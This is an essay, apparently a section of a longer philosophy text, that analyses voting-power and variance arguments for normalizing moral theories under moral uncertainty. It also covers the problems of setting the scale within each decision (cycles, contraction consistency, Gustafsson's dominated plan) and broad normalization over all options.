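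A vote's weight can be a bad guide to its power. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) describes four representatives with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three form a majority, so those three have equal power, and the fourth, known as a dummy player, never affects the result. If each representative is equally likely to vote either way, each of the first three is decisive half the time. The political scientist John Banzhaf used such cases to argue for choosing weights by the power they produce. He wanted a representative's chance of casting a decisive vote to be proportional to the size of their constituency, as *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) explains.

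In a large electorate, a single vote matters only if the others are almost exactly tied, and one can estimate the chance of a tie from how often near-ties occur. Gelman and colleagues report that none of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century was tied, but about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. If the margins in those 500 are assumed to be spread evenly, the chance of an exact tie in an election is about 1 in 80,000. The argument about moral theories uses the same reasoning.

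### Adding a sliver of credence

Voters have one vote each, but theories have different credences. If every credence were a multiple of 10%, one could imagine ten voters divided among the theories in proportion to their credences. Multiples of 1% would need 100 voters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take this to the limit and ask what happens when an agent first gives a theory a tiny amount of credence, knowing nothing about how the rest is divided.

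Let $S$ be the expected choiceworthiness of each option before the change, and let $T$ be the theory's values after normalization. If the sliver is $p$, the new total is $(1-p)S + pT$. Suppose B leads A by $x$ on $S$, but A is better by $d$ on $T$. A overtakes B if

$$x < \frac{p}{1-p}\,d \approx pd$$

With 1% credence in the theory, a difference $d$ of 3 on that theory can overturn a lead of up to about 0.03, and a difference of 6 can overturn one of up to about 0.06. If the distribution of $x$ is smooth, leads this small are all about equally likely, so doubling $d$ doubles the chance of overturning the lead.

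A flip changes the decision only if B was in first place. The chance that a sliver brings three options into contention is proportional to $p^2$, which becomes negligible as $p$ shrinks, so it is enough to add up the pairs. If every pair is equally likely to be nearly tied for first place, then for some constant $\kappa$,

$$\text{chance of changing the decision} \approx \kappa\, p \sum_{\text{pairs}} |T(A) - T(B)|$$

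The sum is proportional to the mean absolute difference between options, so giving every theory the same chance of changing the decision yields MD normalization.

But some changes matter more than others. When A overtakes B, the theory counts this as an improvement of $d$. The expected improvement from each pair is the chance of a flip, which is proportional to $d$, multiplied by $d$ again:

$$\text{expected gain} \approx \kappa\, p \sum_{\text{pairs}} (T(A) - T(B))^2$$

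This is proportional to the variance. If $X$ and $Y$ are the values of two options drawn independently, and $\mu$ is the mean, then

$$E[(X-Y)^2] = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2\mu^2 = 2\,\text{Var}(X)$$

Giving every theory the same expected gain therefore yields variance normalization. The two calculations below are for a theory that spaces three options evenly and a theory that puts one option far above the others.

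| | Even theory | Lopsided theory |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the three options | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 6 |
| Differences between pairs | 3, 3, 6 | 0, 6, 6 |
| Sum of differences | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of squared differences | 54 | 72 |
| Mean squared difference, two independent draws | 12 | 16 |
| Variance | 6 | 8 |

A small amount of credence in either theory has the same chance of changing the decision, so MD leaves the two on the same scale. But a changed decision is always worth 6 on the lopsided theory, while on the even theory it is worth 3 half the time and 6 the other half, or 4.5 on average. Variance normalization compensates by shrinking the lopsided theory's values by a factor of $\sqrt{8/6}$, or about 1.15, relative to the even theory's.

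### Chance or gain?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize the gain. They point out that, under utilitarianism, getting the right result matters much less when deciding whether to prick someone with a pin than when deciding whether to let a million people die. Ordinary measures of voting power ignore such differences because nobody knows how strongly the voters feel, but an interval-scale theory provides that information.

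This is a good reason to care where a theory is decisive, but a weaker reason to call the result equal *say*. If a theory's say is its influence over the choice, its chance of changing the choice seems the more literal measure. Two shareholders with equal votes have an equal say even if one has far more to gain from winning. The gain version also makes Sepielli's complaint about fairness to theories more pressing, since it distributes something like benefits, and theories can't benefit from anything. Its defenders could reply that it is the agent who cares about the gain, because the theory might be true. I think this is reasonable, but it replaces the ideal of equal influence with a different one.

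### One scale for deciding and for measuring

A theory's gain has to be measured in some unit, and the theories have none in common. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore require the gain to be measured on the same scale that the agent uses to make the decision.

Suppose a theory's original values have variance $V$, and the agent multiplies them by $m$ when deciding and by $k$ when measuring gains. The chance of each flip grows in proportion to $m$ and the size of each gain in proportion to $k$, so the expected gain is proportional to $mkV$. If $k$ could be anything, setting it to $1/(mV)$ would make the gains equal for any choice of $m$, so requiring equal gains would rule nothing out. If $k$ must equal $m$, equal gains require $m^2V$ to be the same for every theory, so $m$ must be proportional to one over the standard deviation of the theory's original values.

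A different measuring scale would give a different rule. If the agent measured each gain as a share of the theory's range, $m$ would be proportional to the range divided by the variance. In the earlier six-option decision, f would then win at any credence in theory 2 above 0.41, compared with 0.54 under variance normalization. The agent cannot reach the standard deviation by repeated correction, although it is the only scale that the correction leaves unchanged. Using the new multipliers to measure the gains leads to range normalization, and using the range-normalized multipliers leads back to the range divided by the variance.

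Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl, in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, fix a scale for people's utilities in a similar way. They define a person's power as the loss that person's influence imposes on everyone else, and choose the scale on which a little more power is worth the same to each person. Since they also measure the loss on that scale, the definition looks circular. They reply that the equal-value requirement determines the scale, and that without monetary payments there is no true scale of utility to use instead. The second reply also works for variance normalization if the rule is a substitute for missing comparisons between theories, but not if it is supposed to describe how theories really compare.

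### From the first sliver to full control

The argument equalizes what theories gain when their credence first rises slightly above zero, but equal say is supposed to apply to theories that an agent takes seriously. Theories that gain equally from a very small credence can gain unequally from a larger one. The lopsided theory has one excellent option and two poor ones, and its inversion has one terrible option and two good ones. Suppose, for example, that we normalize both by variance and that the rest of the agent's credence gives the three options totals drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

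A very small credence produces the same expected gain for a theory with one excellent option as for its inversion, which has one terrible option. But if the agent adds a theory's normalized values to those totals at full size, the expected gain is 1.17 standard deviations for the first theory and 0.67 for its inversion. Avoiding one terrible option is easy, so most of the inversion's possible gain comes from the first increases in credence, and further increases add little.

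At full credence, the agent picks the theory's best option instead of one that is, according to the theory, only as good as random. Equalizing that total gain across theories gives max-mean normalization, for the reason Armstrong gave, and max-mean fails the inversion test. Expected gain therefore supports variance normalization if we measure the gain from the first small increase in credence, but max-mean if we measure the gain from full credence. Measuring the first increase keeps the mathematics simple and treats a theory and its inversion alike, but the voting analogy doesn't by itself explain why we should measure there.

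### What the theorem assumes

The formal theorem covers many possible decisions, each with a finite set of options. It uses one probability distribution for the decisions the agent might face and another for the totals that the rest of the agent's credence might produce. It makes five assumptions about these distributions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | The totals vary continuously, without lumps of probability | A rest that is certain to be indifferent, so that any sliver settles the decision |
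| Boundedness | The effect of a sliver, relative to its size, has a finite average across decisions | Finely balanced decisions that make the average infinite |
| First ignorance | Relabelling the options leaves the probabilities unchanged | Knowledge that one option is likelier to lead than another |
| Second ignorance | Almost every combination of totals has positive probability density | Large gaps in the totals that might arise |
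| Third ignorance | One option's availability is independent of which others are available | Options that come together, such as keeping and breaking a promise |

Smoothness excludes cases like the four representatives, where large blocks of votes leave a small one powerless. An agent with credence in only a few known theories might well face such a case, so the theorem applies to someone who doesn't yet know what the credences will be.

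The second ignorance assumption is meant to ensure that near-ties can happen, since otherwise no sliver would have any effect, but its wording doesn't quite ensure this. Exact ties make up a vanishing share of all possible totals, so the density could be positive everywhere else and still fall to zero at a tie. Assuming a positive density at ties would fix this.

### A gap in the proof

One step in the proof multiplies the chance that B is first by the chance that A and B swap, as if these were independent. With only two options, A can overtake B only if B was first, so the extra factor of one half is a mistake. The mistake is harmless within a single decision, because the first ignorance assumption makes the correct factor the same for every pair.

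The last step causes more trouble. It needs the probability that a decision has $n$ options and that A and B are both among them. The proof replaces this with

$$P(n \text{ options}) \times P(A \text{ available}) \times P(B \text{ available})$$

The third ignorance assumption lets the proof separate A from B, but not either of them from the number of options. A is generally more likely to be available when a decision has more options.

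The step is exact only if the set of options never changes. In decisions with $n$ options, the options' chances of being available must add up to $n$. If those chances didn't depend on the size of the decision, their sum couldn't either, so every decision would be the same size. But if options also appear independently, the size will vary unless each option is either always or never available.

Suppose A and B are always available and C is available half the time. The theorem's formula gives the difference between A and B twice the weight of the difference between A and C. If the other theories' totals for the options are independent draws from one symmetric distribution, it should get three times the weight, because A and B are the only contenders when C is missing. The formula therefore understates the influence of a theory on which the choice between A and B matters most.

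For a fixed set of options, both results still hold. Equal chances give MD normalization, and equal expected gains give variance normalization. When decisions differ in their number of options, the expected gain is still proportional to the variance within each decision, but the constant of proportionality depends on that number. With standard normal totals, the gain per unit of credence is 1.13 times the variance for two options and 2.76 times for 200.

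That is a fairly small adjustment. In the earlier example of a promise theory and a theory about 200 charities, equalizing Euclidean distance shrinks the charity theory's values ten times as much as the promise theory's, while equalizing expected gain shrinks them only about 1.6 times as much. The voting-power argument therefore supports something close to the ordinary average variance across decisions, even though the theorem's exact formula fails.

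### Theories that agree, and options that can't win

The first ignorance assumption is much harder to accept as a description of real moral theories. Almost all of them condemn torturing someone for fun, so the rest of an agent's credence is very unlikely to leave that option nearly tied for first place. Without the assumption, the expected gain becomes

$$p \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{AB}\,(T(A) - T(B))^2$$

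where $w_{AB}$ reflects how likely A and B are to be nearly tied for first. This is generally not proportional to the variance.

The weights can differ a great deal. Suppose the other theories' combined lead for one option over another is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A near-tie is then about 7.4 times as likely when the average lead is 0 as when it is 2. A theory that distinguishes only between options in the second kind of choice would need differences in value about 2.7 times as large to produce the same expected gain as a theory that does so only in the first.

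If the weights reflect which options can win, the six-option decision depends only on the difference between c and f. Equalizing either the chance or the gain then gives the same result as normalizing over the Pareto frontier, with or without a hopeless seventh option. But under the first ignorance assumption, the hopeless option is as likely to win as any other, so it still distorts the scale. Voting power could solve this problem, which also affects the distance argument, but the theorem's assumptions rule out that solution.

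Elections show how much such an assumption can matter. If voters decide by independent coin flips, the margin in an election with a million voters has a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, and real margins are usually far larger. The coin-flip model also implies that presidential elections are much closer in large states than in small ones, which led Banzhaf and others to conclude that the US Electoral College favours voters in large states. Gelman and colleagues found that margins from 1960 to 2000 shrank only slightly as states got larger, and that voters in large states had no such advantage.

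But they don't recommend equalizing power as measured from actual results either. After the 2000 election, that would have meant lowering New Mexico's weight because its vote was close and raising Massachusetts's because its vote wasn't, then changing both when opinion shifted. A scale that equalized moral theories' actual influence would have the same drawback, since it would change whenever the agent's credences did. It would also scale up a theory for disagreeing with a consensus. An agent could reasonably prefer a scale that ignores which theories currently agree, just as a constitution might ignore which voters do. That argument supports ignorance as a rule of procedure, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that theories will have equal influence on the decisions the agent actually faces.

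### Does support from both arguments favour variance?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance normalization is the best statistical rule because it is the only one that both arguments support. In their account, only the distance argument supports MADAM and range normalization, and only the voting-power argument supports MD. They also think the most natural version of each argument leads to variance normalization. MacAskill and colleagues present only the versions that lead to variance normalization and don't mention MD. They say the principle of equal say strongly supports variance normalization, and they find the voting-power argument more compelling than the distance argument.

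Variance is not the only normalization the distance argument can support, since a contrived metric makes it support MD as well. The case for variance over MD therefore depends on which versions of the arguments are natural. The distance argument gives little reason to square the differences beyond the convenience of Euclidean geometry. The voting-power argument does give a reason, because a larger difference makes a theory more likely to change the decision and also makes the change better by that theory's standards. If that reason is good, it supports variance without the distance argument, and the convenience of Euclidean geometry can't replace it if it fails.

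The agreement between these two arguments is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Both treat all options as interchangeable, so both have trouble with options that can't win. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) uses its own assumptions to derive a form of variance voting in a third way, from a game in which theories compete for votes. Because all three arguments lead to variance, it is a sensible default for an agent who has no idea which options will be in contention. If the agent does know, the voting-power argument supports giving more weight to the differences between likely winners.

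## What goes wrong when the scale is set within each decision

Every statistical rule computes its statistic over a set of options, and the simplest choice is the options the agent has now. Narrow normalization uses that set, so the agent works out a new scale for each decision. Lockhart's rule is narrow, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version of variance normalization.

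One of their two main reasons for preferring a narrow scale is practical. To use a scale based on all possible options, someone who is thinking of lying to a friend would need to know roughly where that lie falls among everything anyone could do, according to each theory. On a narrow scale, she only has to compare the lie with her other options this afternoon. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which came out in the same year and shares two authors with the book, reaches the opposite conclusion. It grants that narrow rules are easier to use, but its aim is to establish which choice is correct, and it treats the choice of a usable procedure as a separate question.

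The practical advantage is also smaller than it looks, because people rarely list everything they could do. Someone deciding whether to lie to a friend could also slap the friend or set fire to the curtains. Under a narrow rule, these options affect the scale even though she would never consider them. If she leaves them out, her scale depends on which options happened to come to mind.

### Two options and the loss of stakes

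When there are only two options, a theory's values contain a single difference, $d$. The range is then $d$, and the other five statistics are all $d/2$. Dividing by the statistic therefore leaves the same gap between the options on every theory, whatever $d$ was. Option A beats option B if the theories that rank A higher have more total credence than the theories that rank B higher. (With unequal weights on the two options, this remains true of every rule except max-mean and mean-min.)

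Suppose an agent has credence 0.55 in a Kantian theory that condemns all lies equally and 0.45 in utilitarianism. In one decision, a lie would spare a friend a moment's embarrassment, and in another, a lie would save a million lives. Regardless of this difference in stakes, every narrow rule forbids both lies, and would require both if the credences were swapped.

Sepielli raised this objection against Lockhart, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it a more important reason to reject narrow rules than the cycles described below. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they use normalization only for theories with no true comparison, so there is no fact about relative stakes that a narrow rule could misrepresent.

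This reply leaves out comparisons within each theory. On utilitarianism, saving a million lives matters vastly more than preventing a moment's embarrassment, while on the Kantian theory the two lies are equally wrong. Whatever exchange rate the agent adopts between the theories, the ratio of utilitarian to Kantian stakes must therefore be vastly larger in the second decision than in the first. This conclusion requires no comparison between the theories, because the exchange rate cancels out. MacAskill and colleagues reject a purely ordinal voting rule for interval-scale theories because it discards information about the size of differences, but narrow variance normalization discards the same information when there are only two options.

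The loss can leave the agent worse off by every theory's standards. Sepielli made this complaint about Lockhart's rule, and Tarsney lists it among the rule's fatal drawbacks. For example, an agent might have equal credence in three theories and face three separate decisions, in each of which she can act or refrain. Refraining is worth 0 on every theory, and values add up across decisions.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
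|---|---|---|---|
| Act in the first decision | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Act in the second decision | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Act in the third decision | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Act in all three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In each decision, theories with two thirds of the credence favour acting, so every narrow rule recommends acting. The agent ends up with −1 on every theory, when she could have had 0 by refraining throughout. If she had faced the three decisions as a single choice among eight combinations, all three theories would have had the same spread, and the same rules would have recommended refraining every time. What she does therefore depends on how she divides her choices into decisions.

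### The cycle

A narrow rule can also produce cyclic choices. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with three theories, R, S and T, and three options. The last column shows each option's expected choiceworthiness if the numbers are already on a common scale.

| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
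| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

If only A and B are available, B is better on R and T, which together have 0.7 of the credence, so the agent picks B. If only B and C are available, C is better on R and S, which also have 0.7, so she picks C. If only A and C are available, A is better on S and T, which have 0.6, so she picks A. She therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Majority voting can produce the same pattern for the same reason.

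A fixed scale would reverse only the third choice. C is better than A by 2 on R, while A is better than C by only 1 on each of the other theories. On a fixed scale, C wins because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 exceeds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The narrow rule shrinks R's gap of 2 to the size of the others, so A wins.

Philosophers often argue that cyclical choices are irrational because someone could exploit them with a money pump, also called a value pump. Suppose the agent has A, and a trader offers to swap it for B, then B for C, and then C for a version of A that is slightly worse on every theory. If she judges each swap separately by a narrow rule, she accepts all three and ends up with a worse version of what she started with.

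MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such arguments have much force, citing a 2017 paper in which Arif Ahmed argued that people with cyclical preferences are not exploitable. Johan Gustafsson replies that very little backward induction (working out the last choice first and reasoning back from it) is enough to defeat Ahmed's defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the cycle against narrow rules but don't treat it as decisive. In any case, the agent can lose out without a trader, as the three separate decisions above show.

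### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

When A, B and C are all available, the theories have the same three values in different orders, so every rule puts them on the same scale and C wins. But if B becomes unavailable, the agent switches from C to A, although she wasn't going to choose B.

Setting the scale within each decision violates contraction consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as the condition that if an option is permissible in some set, it must stay permissible in any smaller set that still contains it. The condition is one of the axioms used to derive expected utility theory, so it is awkward for a version of MEC to violate it.

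People often call conditions of this kind the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Kenneth Arrow's condition of that name is different. If we apply his condition to theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* states it, the ranking of A and C would depend only on which theories rank A above C. An agent with a fixed exchange rate violates it too, because she also considers how far apart the theories place A and C.

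Arrow's condition is too strong for anyone who thinks stakes should count. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls imposing it on ethical methods of combining preferences an "unfortunate idea" and says many others agree. That is a good reason not to hold Arrow's version against normalization. But someone can reject Arrow's version and still insist on a weaker one, on which adding or removing an option should not reverse the agent's ranking of two others. Narrow normalization violates this weaker version, while a fixed exchange rate satisfies it.

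This happens under variance normalization in the earlier six-option example. The agent has credence 0.45 in theory 1 and 0.55 in theory 2. Option c is better than f by 1 on theory 1 and worse by 5 on theory 2. We then add an option g, worth 0 on theory 1 and −20 on theory 2, so it is worse than c on both theories.

The values on theory 1 are now three 1s and four 0s, so the variance is 3/7 × 4/7, or about 0.245. On theory 2, the values add up to 10 and their squares to 602, so the variance is 602/7 − (10/7)², or about 83.96. The table gives the results.

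| | Six options | With g added |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, theory 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Standard deviation, theory 2 | 2.94 | 9.16 |
| Theory 2 units that count for as much as one theory 1 unit | 5.89 | 18.52 |
| Normalized total for c | 1.834 | 1.209 |
| Normalized total for f | 1.868 | 0.600 |
| f wins if credence in theory 2 exceeds | 0.541 | 0.787 |

The agent switches from f to c. Other rules have the same problem. Under MADAM normalization, the credence required to choose f rises from 0.444 to 0.712, so the agent again switches to c. The option doesn't have to be terrible to cause this. Under variance normalization, a value of 1 on theory 2 would have been low enough, which is between the values of two of the original options on that theory, 0 and 4.

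The agent knew how bad g would be on theory 2 before g became available. A defender could say that g is relevant because it shows that a gap of 5 is small by the standards of theory 2. But if that is a reason to shrink theory 2's values, it was equally a reason when g was unavailable.

Even adding a copy of the winning option can make that option lose. Suppose that, instead of g, the agent gets a second way of doing f, with exactly the same values. Theory 2's standard deviation rises to 3.24, and c now beats f by 1.758 to 1.698.

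MacAskill and colleagues recognize a problem of this kind in an example where two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Dividing one option into two equivalent versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, although nothing morally important has changed. Their solution is the measure over options, in which the two versions share the original option's weight.

Gustafsson points out that this doesn't help when the duplicate is an additional option rather than a division of an old one. The old option keeps its weight, the new one adds its own, and the variance changes as before. One could make all duplicates share one weight, but that would not deal with options that differ very slightly, or with options like g.

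### A plan that is worse on every theory

The problems so far arise with fixed credences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, describes another for an agent who expects to learn something about morality. The agent starts with credence 1/2 in each of two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to $1/2 + e$, where $e$ is less than 1/4. Her options also depend on which theory the paper supports. In either case, she can take a compromise or follow the supported theory.

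| News | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports theory 1 | Follow theory 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Supports theory 1 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Supports theory 2 | Follow theory 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Supports theory 2 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

Once she hears the news, she has two options and more credence in the theory it supports. Under every narrow rule, she should therefore follow that theory, whichever it is.

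Gustafsson then calculates what this plan is worth on each theory before the news. If theory 1 is true, the news is more likely to support it. The probability that theory 1 is true and the news supports it is $\frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{2} + e)$, and dividing by the credence of 1/2 in theory 1 gives $\frac{1}{2} + e$. On theory 1, the plan is therefore worth

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + e\right) \times 5 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - e\right) \times 1 = 3 + 4e$$

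By symmetry, it is also worth $3 + 4e$ on theory 2. Always compromising is worth 4 on each theory, which is more whenever $e$ is below 1/4. If the news will move her credence by 0.1, the narrow rule leads her to a plan worth 3.4 on each theory instead of 4. We can see this is a mistake without comparing the theories, because always compromising is better on each one.

A fixed exchange rate prevents this, even if it is arbitrary. Let one unit on theory 2 count for as much as $k$ units on theory 1. After news that supports theory 1, following it gains 1 on theory 1 and loses 3 on theory 2, so the agent does so only if $\frac{1}{2} + e > 3k(\frac{1}{2} - e)$. After news that supports theory 2, she follows it only if $k(\frac{1}{2} + e) > 3(\frac{1}{2} - e)$. Multiplying the two conditions together eliminates $k$ and gives

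$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + e\right)^2 > 9\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - e\right)^2$$

which is true only if $e$ is above 1/4. So for any smaller shift, no value of $k$ leads her to follow the news both ways. A very large or small $k$ would lead her to side with the same theory each time, but that plan is at least the best one on that theory.

Her options in the first case depend on which argument she reads, which may seem contrived, so Gustafsson gives a second case in which chance determines them after she has read the paper. Compromising is always worth 6 on both theories. Half the time, the alternative is worth 7 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and the other half it is the reverse. Under a narrow rule, she takes the alternative whenever it is worth 7 on the theory she has come to favour. This plan is worth $5 + 3e$ on each theory. If the shift $e$ is below 1/3, that is less than the 6 she would get by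 always compromising.

One might also question the use of probabilities that depend on which theory is true, since the news is equally likely to favor either theory. Using 1/2 throughout wouldn't help the narrow rule, because its plan in the first case would be worth 3 on each theory instead of $3 + 4e$. Gustafsson also shows that this change would count against MEC even when the theories share a unit. Suppose the news will raise credence in one theory to 3/4, and the agent can then choose 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, or 2 on that theory and 6 on the other. MEC selects the first option, which has an expected value of 4 rather than 3. If both kinds of news had probability 1/2 on each theory, always taking the first option would have an expected value of 3 on each theory, while always taking the second would have 4. Using 1/2 would therefore penalize the agent for responding to evidence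 that is more likely to support the true theory.

### Replies to the sequential argument

The agent could choose a plan before the news arrives and then stick to it, a policy known as resolute choice. If she applies range or variance normalization to her four possible plans while her credences are still equal, she chooses the plan of always compromising, and the problem disappears. Gustafsson objects that a resolute agent has to ignore new moral evidence, and that nothing explains why a choice made at the time of planning should override later ones.

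The first objection fits a resolute version of My Favourite Theory, in which the agent picks a theory in advance and follows it whatever news arrives. It is less fair as an objection to resolute normalization, because there the agent takes the news into account when she calculates what each plan is worth. The second objection is harder to answer. If she had planned a week earlier, her credences and her list of possible plans might have been different, and so might her scale. It is unclear why the scale from either date should bind her.

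Doubts about value pumps are less relevant here than to the cycle. Gustafsson's agent makes only one choice, so nobody can lead her through a series of trades. The argument also doesn't require her to have cyclical preferences over a fixed set of options. It assumes only that a good method shouldn't commit her to a plan when another available plan has higher expected value on every theory she takes seriously.

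Another reply is to normalize over a wider set of options. The agent could, for example, compute each theory's statistic over all the plans that were available at the start, which leads her to compromise. But Gustafsson objects that her choice after the news would then depend partly on the options she would have had if the news had gone the other way. He thinks a conscientious person should ignore options she can no longer reach. The agent could instead use all possible options, but some theories, such as total utilitarianism, then have no best or worst option, and she needs weights that keep their variance finite. Gustafsson considers the proposed weights, which come from her original credences, an implausible basis for deciding what she ought to do now.

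He also argues that the difficulty is general. Suppose an agent has two options and two theories that rank them in opposite ways, and she won't compare the sizes of the differences. Only her slightly higher credence in one theory then distinguishes them, so it is hard to see how she could do anything except follow that theory. If she also ignores options that are no longer available, she must follow whichever theory the news supports, which is the plan worth $3 + 4e$.

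### Which other methods have these problems

Several methods that never rescale anything have the same defects, so rescaling isn't the source of the trouble. Gustafsson applies his argument to My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda Rule. My Favourite Option picks the option most likely to be right. The Borda Rule, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend for theories that only rank options, scores an option under each theory by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and weights those scores by credence. With two options and two opposed theories, all three methods follow the theory with more credence, so they all lead to the dominated plan.

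MacAskill and colleagues also show that removing an option can change which of the remaining options the Borda Rule selects. A manager called Jason has credence 0.3 in a theory that ranks three job applicants A, B, C, credence 0.3 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and credence 0.4 in one that ranks them C, A, B. The Borda Rule selects C. If A withdraws, the rule selects B instead, because the theories that rank B above C have a combined credence of 0.6.

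The table compares the methods, assuming that each theory's own ranking is consistent and that the agent applies the Borda Rule only to the available options.

| Method | Ignores the size of the stakes when there are two options | Can choose in a cycle | Adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others | Can lead to Gustafsson's dominated plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow variance normalization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
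| Borda Rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| My Favourite Option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| My Favourite Theory | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MEC with a fixed exchange rate | No | No | No | No |

My Favourite Theory does better than narrow normalization on two of these tests, because an agent with fixed credences always follows the same ranking. It would also avoid the loss in the earlier case with three separate decisions, since following the same theory each time produces the best result by that theory's standards. Narrow normalization has the advantage of being able to find a compromise when there are three or more options, but not when there are only two.

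MacAskill and colleagues accept that someone could reasonably reject narrow rules for violating contraction consistency, but they think the broader version has more serious problems. That judgment is easier to defend for a single decision with a natural list of options than for a method someone intends to use throughout life. Over many decisions, a changing scale can make the agent worse off on every theory, which a fixed scale can't do. Gustafsson concludes that MEC may still be the best approach even if its exchange rates are partly arbitrary, as long as the agent never changes them. A statistical rule can supply fixed rates only if it always calculates its statistic from the same options with the same weights.

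## Setting the scale over all possible options

In broad normalization, an agent keeps the exchange rates between theories fixed by computing each theory's statistic once, over every decision she might face. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends a version in which she finds the variance of a theory's values within each possible decision and averages these variances, weighting each by the probability of facing that decision. She then divides the theory's values in every decision by the square root of this average.

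Suppose she has credence 0.55 in a Kantian theory on which every lie is worse than the truth by 1, and 0.45 in utilitarianism. Suppose also that she is equally likely to face two kinds of decision. In the trivial kind, a lie spares a friend's feelings and is better than the truth by 1 on utilitarianism. In the grave kind, a lie saves a life and is better by 100. Two equally weighted options that differ by $d$ have a variance of $d^2/4$, so the Kantian theory's average variance is 0.25, with a square root of 0.5. Utilitarianism's average variance is (0.25 + 2,500)/2, or about 1,250, with a square root of about 35.4.

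| | Trivial decision | Grave decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian gap, normalized | 2 | 2 |
| Utilitarian gap, normalized | 0.028 | 2.83 |
| Case against lying, weighted by credence | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Case for lying, weighted by credence | 0.013 | 1.27 |
| Broad variance normalization | Tell the truth | Lie |
| Narrow variance normalization | Tell the truth | Tell the truth |

Unlike the narrow rule, the broad rule keeps the 100-to-1 ratio between the two utilitarian gaps, but what it recommends also depends on how common grave decisions are. If half the decisions are grave, utilitarianism's divisor is 35.4, and the agent should lie to save a life unless her credence in the Kantian theory is above 0.59. If only one decision in 100 is grave, the divisor drops to about 5 and the credence threshold rises to 0.91.

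One could instead compute a single statistic over every conceivable option. Tarsney reports that Sepielli suggested this for the range, without endorsing it, and called the proposal the "Conceivability PEMT", after the initials of Lockhart's principle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that on many moral views an option's value depends on what else the agent could have done, so an option may have no single value to include.

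Pooling has another drawback, which is easy to see for the variance:

$$\text{pooled variance} = \text{average variance within decisions} + \text{variance of the decisions' mean values}$$

The last term measures differences between decisions, but no one chooses which decision they face. If a theory rates everything that could happen in a rich country above everything that could happen in a poor one, pooling shrinks the theory's values even for an agent who can't affect which country she lives in. Averaging within decisions leaves this term out.

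### Where the weights come from

Either version needs a measure over options. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill describes a measure as a way of giving possibilities a size. Drinking tea tomorrow, for example, takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea tomorrow at 3pm with one's left hand. Even an infinite list of options can have weights that sum to 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

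Giving every option equal weight makes the scale depend on how finely the options are divided, and if there are infinitely many separate options, no equal weights sum to 1. When options vary continuously, there is more than one way to weight them equally. Suppose a donor can give any amount from £1 to £1,000. On theory 1, a gift's value is proportional to the amount, and on theory 2 it is proportional to the logarithm of the amount. If every £1 range gets the same weight, one unit on theory 2 counts for about 296 units on theory 1 under variance normalization. If every tenfold range (£1 to £10, £10 to £100 and £100 to £1,000) gets the same weight, and so on within each range, it counts for about 114.

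The agent could use her current credences about which options she will face. The principle of equal say seems to favour this, since a theory's influence on her life depends on the decisions she actually faces. But when she has to choose, she knows which decision she faces. If all her credence is on that decision, the broad rule becomes the narrow one, as Gustafsson points out.

She could avoid this by using her credences about the rest of her life, but then the scale changes as she learns. Suppose her credence in the Kantian theory is 0.7 and she expects one decision in 100 to be grave. Under the rule, she should lie when a lie would save a life. She then takes a job on a crisis line, where half of her decisions will be grave, and under the same rule she should no longer tell such lies. She has learned nothing about morality, but saving lives now counts for less because she will have more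 chances to do it.

She might even take the job because she plans to tell whatever lies would save lives, while knowing that her scale will forbid those lies once she starts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention this kind of problem, in which an agent should choose something she knows she will then wish she hadn't. It is one reason they recommend setting the scale with the agent's fundamental prior, the credences she would have before any evidence. Evidence can't change that prior, so the scale stays fixed.

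Subjective Bayesians, who think rationality puts few limits on a person's starting credences, treat an agent's prior as a brute psychological fact, while objective Bayesians think there are facts about what it should be. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't take sides, and they accept that agents with different priors may need different scales. If the rule is used to compare several people's preferences, everyone needs the same prior. They argue that this adds no new burden, because when people disagree about probabilities, social preferences already can't be both coherent and faithful to unanimous individual preferences.

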